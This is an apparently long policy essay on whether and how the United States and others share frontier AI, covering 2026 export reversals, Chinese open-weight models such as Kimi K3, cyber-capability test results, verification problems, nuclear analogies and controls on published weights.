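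The administration dropped the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Even then, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish whether the unpublished framework lets companies share models with foreign governments. Keeping British testers out could have hurt the United States, because Britain's institute finds flaws in American models and worked with its American counterpart on China's strongest model.

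These reversals came more from improvisation than from any plan to subordinate allies. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that they will still produce a lasting hierarchy, in which the United States keeps the strongest systems and close allies get versions that are delayed, limited or easier to withdraw. It proposes that, before that happens, Washington agree to tell allies what determines their level of access and when it could cut them off, while allies commit to common security standards and to reporting incidents.

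### National AI and what it costs

Governments that doubt such promises can try to build their own AI, as Europe built Galileo when it doubted GPS. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Emirates have reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, Saudi Arabia's Humain plans to spend more than $100 billion, and the European Union hopes to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together, the gigafactories would have fewer chips than a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000.

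This spending buys less independence than its size would imply. According to an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, about 70% of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The Gulf states use American chips under conditions set by the United States. Europe also imports its chips, and its industry pays about twice the American price for electricity. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and their companies made all fifty top-ranked models.

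Navigation satellites were easier to duplicate than frontier AI models, because Galileo remained a good substitute for GPS once it was in orbit, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a single large training run is likely to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A country that matched the leaders would have to spend more to match them again the following year.

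Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries not to try. For tens or low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can run models on computers it controls, which protects its most sensitive work from a sudden cut-off. It can adapt a model to its own language for less than $10 million. Many smaller countries are already doing this, mostly with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Since 2025, many of the best open-weight models have been Chinese.

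### China's open-weight models

On 16 July 2026, a little over two weeks after the United States lifted its ban, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish them by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the model's cyber abilities and published the results on 23 July.

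ExploitBench tests how well a model can write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. In a second test, a model had to carry out a 32-step break-in on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
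|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws used to run the attacker's own code (of 41) | 0 | about 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 (strongest models) |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models, but it could sometimes take over a weakly defended network without human help, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The comparison probably overstates what users of the American models can do, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and try to remove its safeguards. A somewhat weaker model that nobody could withdraw was attractive to defenders abroad who had just lost access to Fable for eighteen days. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on foreign policy, argues that each unpredictable American pause pushes companies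 and governments towards Chinese models.

Observers disagree about why Chinese companies give away models that are expensive to train. The simplest explanation is commercial. Free models win users and push down the prices that American companies can charge, and foreigners who would not send their data to a Chinese server may run a Chinese model on their own computers. American chip controls may be another reason, because a company with too few chips to serve the world can let users run its models on their own hardware. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that publishing earned his company respect and helped it attract talent.

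Others see the Chinese companies' releases as state strategy. In July 2025 the Chinese government published a plan for governing AI worldwide that promoted open-source cooperation and help for developing countries, which would also spread Chinese technology and standards. But the American company Meta was publishing model weights for commercial reasons before Chinese companies led the field, so the releases alone are poor evidence of a government plan. The government has had good reason not to interfere, since the companies' choices suited its diplomacy.

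American companies disagreed about how to respond. On 22 July, after reports that the administration might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies asked it to base safeguards on a model's capabilities and use, not on whether its weights are public. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week. The August framework left out open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it restricts an open model after release, and it depends on voluntary cooperation that Chinese laboratories have no reason to offer.

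Foreign governments cannot count on a steady supply of Chinese models either. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China also has export controls and could restrict later generations of its companies' models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. A government that relies on these models in case the United States cuts off access therefore depends on Beijing for each new generation, though it can keep the weights it has already downloaded.

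## Which lessons hold for AI

Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June 2026, but a government that has downloaded Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can keep it permanently. The companies offered the same kind of technology, one as a service and the other as downloadable weights, and each form resembles a different earlier case. The table compares chips, model weights, access through a service and safety methods on the features that mattered most in those cases.

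| Feature | Chips | Model weights | Access through a service | Safety methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by the recipient | Very hard | Almost free | Partial, through distillation | Easy for general ideas |
| Tacit knowledge | Essential to make chips, modest to use them | Little to run a model, more to improve it | Almost none | Little for protocols, much for verification devices |
| Provider's power to revoke | Future deliveries only | None | Immediate | None |
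| Provider's view of the use | Poor | None | Good | Poor |
| Alternative supply | Limited but growing | Chinese models, behind the best American ones | Several American and Chinese companies | Plentiful |
| Worst harm | A rival trains its own frontier model | Anyone can run a dangerous model without safeguards | An attack that the provider misses | A method that also makes a rival's models more capable |
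| Main owners | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies, universities and governments |
| Closest earlier case | Jet engines | PGP encryption | GPS | Coded locks |

Chips are harder to copy than the Nene jet engine was. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed for advanced AI chips, and in 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made about 90% of those chips, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). A country without a chip industry can't copy what it buys, so the main danger in selling to it is smuggling. The seller can't see what the chips compute and has no special fuel to withhold, so its leverage comes from being able to withhold the next generation of chips.

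Renting out chips gives the owner more control than selling them, because the owner can cut off a customer's access, though it can't take back a model the customer has already trained. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how the US government reopened a route for H200 sales to China in January 2026 while interest grew in Congress in restricting remote access to advanced chips. If the aim is to keep the power to revoke access, it makes more sense to restrict sales and allow remote access.

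Published weights spread as easily as PGP did. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can get round a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. But the largest models need far more hardware than PGP. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte per weight, holding it in memory takes 35 Nvidia H100 chips. That is too much for a laptop, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily obtain the chips.

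Offering AI as a service allows more precise control over access than GPS did, because the developer receives every request and can refuse a single user. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access are often best placed to act on misuse. The June order made this control less precise by sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic could not check.

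Sharing a definition of an AI incident resembles sharing the idea of a coded lock. A safety method that also makes models more capable is closer to model weights, because sharing it can't be undone.

Private companies own frontier AI, whereas governments paid for wartime radar, GPS and the early reactors and could largely decide on their own to share them. A government that wants to share frontier AI has to persuade a company, and one that wants to withhold it has to stop a company that earns more as it gains users. Encryption and commercial satellites are better precedents in this respect.

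### Why promises about AI are hard to check

A state that offers technology in return for restraint needs to know whether the recipient is keeping its promise. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difficulty of checking this to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It is low if the two look alike, come from the same factories and operate in the same places, or if a state can quickly turn one into the other. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. It is high if the technology is cheap and has many uses.

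If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need close inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is built into many systems, inspections are dangerous because inspectors checking one weapon also learn about others. States can usually manage either problem alone. When both occur, any check good enough to catch cheating reveals too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

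| | Few uses | Woven into the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006: no agreements |

Some of the 24 technologies in the study changed position over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but both sides launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads. The United States wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the two countries could agree on limits without inspections.

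By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Reagan administration concluded that it could not verify a ban without inspections that would expose military and commercial secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because only a system's inner workings would show whether it was military, and AI will be part of too many other systems for states to open it to inspection. Their explanation of the satellite talks is persuasive, but the evidence for AI is thinner. Only five of their cases fall in the dead zone, and for one of them, motor vehicles, they list no attempt at an agreement. They also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, though they expect AI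 to be used largely in that way.

The forms of AI also differ in how easily they can be checked. An inspector can count the chips in a large data centre without reading any code. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes work by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if it focused on chips. A count shows how much computing power a state has, but not how the state uses it. Inspectors might therefore be able to check a limit on the size of training runs, but they could not check a promise to use AI only for peaceful purposes, like the one India made about its reactor.

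Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments restrict behaviour instead of possession, for instance by agreeing not to attack certain targets. This avoids inspections, but states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a power company, but not for an engineered pandemic.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works widely acknowledge that AI is software, that private companies develop it, that it changes faster than institutions can, and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her selection favours this conclusion, since she included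 only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations.

The failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946 can serve as a warning for AI. The United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. This is a problem for the deal Stafford and Trager modelled, in which the laggard agrees to stay behind. A laggard that expects to catch up, as the Soviet Union did by 1949, has little reason to accept.

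AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues more broadly against the comparison. AI has uses across the whole economy, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI also has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, because chips are smuggled and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs. Even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

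The point about inputs is overstated. Plutonium and enriched uranium are made in industrial plants rather than mined, and Kemp's study of centrifuges suggests that most countries could now build their own enrichment plants. Nuclear controls also mostly delayed countries rather than stopping them, as the essay says chip controls do. The point about gradual value is stronger, because it means withholding the best model denies a rival much less than withholding a first bomb would. But the essay accepts that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, which is what supporters of control fear.

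### Chips for Peace and an AI agency

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would copy the structure of Atoms for Peace. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, especially with poorer countries, and keep high-risk systems from non-members. The United States and its allies would have leverage because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and models.

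The nuclear record suggests that the kind of benefit matters most. Imported fuel kept Taiwan dependent on its supplier, while India could run the CIRUS reactor alone. The benefits O'Keefe lists include subsidised access to models, dedicated computing capacity for running them, help with local adaptation, training and cash. Model access and hosted capacity work like fuel, because the supplier can cut them off. O'Keefe warns that a member might defect and keep any chips or weights it had received. The benefits that are safest for the supplier therefore leave the recipient most exposed to a cut-off, and after June 2026 many governments would hesitate to rely on them. O'Keefe wants procedures that restrain powerful members from acting unilaterally, and these now look essential to the bargain.

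The threat of expulsion also works only if suppliers act together. The Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union, but China would not necessarily belong to Chips for Peace, and O'Keefe expected it to offer technology with fewer conditions. China now does this with its open-weight models. An expelled member would lose the newest chips and the best models, but could still use Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

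Exchanging benefits for safety commitments is more promising on a smaller scale. A government could get early access to a model for its network defenders in return for reporting incidents and guarding its copies. The supplier could check much of this through the service. Verifying a promise never to build a dangerous model would require far more intrusive checks, and O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows whether these are possible at an acceptable cost. He also expects that states will find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than private ones.

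An international agency could set standards without inspecting everything. In O'Keefe's version, the agency would negotiate standards and members would write them into national law, while the agency's experts, other members and national intelligence services looked for violations. Many of the works Hatz reviews question whether an "IAEA for AI" could monitor software that changes so quickly, and some note that the IAEA has struggled with enforcement. An agency that counted chips would also share the IAEA's old weakness of seeing mainly what states declare, and chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation that inspectors could detect. AI Frontiers favors bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinates safety rules for a technology that everybody already has. That approach suits ordinary AI better than AI that could help design a pathogen.

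### The case for withholding the most capable models

The danger of catastrophic misuse has grown since O'Keefe wrote in July 2024. He cited a RAND exercise in which people planning a simulated biological attack got answers from language models that were inconsistent or easy to find online. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts, according to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025).

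Iraq's engineers failed at enrichment partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. O'Keefe worries that a model able to troubleshoot an attacker's work in real time could supply that knowledge. Earlier suppliers also dealt with at most a couple of hundred governments, most of which had something to lose, but anyone can download a published model. If one person in ten million would attempt a mass killing with such help, a model with a million users would probably reach no such person, but one with a billion users would reach about a hundred.

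A lead in AI may also matter more than a lead in any earlier technology. If models speed up the research that produces their successors, a country a few months ahead could pull further away, and giving a rival the current model would help it build the next one. Theft by spies can also help rivals keep up. In a study Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord infers from Soviet spying at Los Alamos that rival AI teams would stay close behind.

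Finally, published weights cannot be recalled. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after publication, everyone who kept the file can use it, so the earlier argument for waiting before an irreversible step applies strongly here.

Critics answer that withholding achieves little if others will supply the technology. Cody (2026) writes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the June order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. An August 2026 essay in Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would steer universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models.

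They also argue that withholding hurts allies, because allies defend networks that run the same software as American ones. A flaw they can't find endangers Americans too. Unpredictable rules cause distrust as well. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) wrote in February that many countries were building their own AI partly in case Washington changed the rules or used their dependence against them.

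These replies are good arguments against the June order, but much of the case for withholding still holds. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at attacking software, so foreign supply did not yet cover the most dangerous abilities. Even a lag of a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems. Chinese supply may also shrink. CNAS cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had talked with three leading companies about curbing overseas access, including a possible ban on publishing their most advanced models. Beijing proposed export controls on AI technologies that October, though AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already released as open source.

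Allied defenders' needs justify giving them access through a service, but not publishing the weights for everyone. Distrust is a serious problem, but clear rules and advance notice could reduce it without sharing any technology. None of the replies covers how a society would defend itself if a published model made it easy to create a pathogen. Software companies can release a patch within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

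The case for withholding is also incomplete, because it does not explain why nationality should be the test. An American extremist using a model without safeguards is as dangerous as a foreign one, while a hospital in Lyon is no threat. Fear of catastrophic misuse supports limits based on what a model can do and whether its users have been vetted. Only the fear of losing a lead supports limits on foreign states, and it applies much more strongly to China than to France.

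### What controls can do once weights are public

Once a model's weights are published, export controls on them achieve little. American export rules exempt widely disseminated software, as Harvard Law Review notes. Sharma (2026) doubts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a ban on downloads would be lawful. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

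Further training of open models is one possible chokepoint. The withdrawn January 2025 framework covered closed models built on published weights if the developer had added enough training. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations or a quarter of the model's total training computation, whichever was higher. The framework also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than was needed to match the best open model. Its limits would therefore have loosened automatically as open models improved, unlike the Cold War encryption rules, which did not take foreign products into account. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the framework left most open-source development uncontrolled.

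Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 will lack the hardware to run it themselves and will need a hosting company, which can watch for misuse much as Anthropic can. Kimi K3's licence already requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot. According to Sharma, the Trump administration was considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Holding hosts liable for ignoring obvious misuse would use their ability to monitor customers, but holding them liable for hosting the models at all would send those customers to foreign hosts that Washington cannot supervise.

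Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. This protects government data but does little to slow the spread of a model. Export law may also cover a model's answers. Another Just Security essay argues that frontier models can probably produce technical information that export rules control, regardless of how the weights are treated. But the rules, it argues, assume a known sender and recipient, and there is no sender to license when a person runs a model at home.

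The supplier also keeps control over what it publishes next. Sharma compares this with Huawei's network equipment, whose buyers became dependent on Huawei because they needed it for each upgrade. In 2006 Ethiopia accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese credit to build a telephone network with equipment from the Chinese company ZTE. Ethiopia later had to split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. Users of open-weight models can switch more easily, and several Southeast Asian projects deliberately build on both American and Chinese models.
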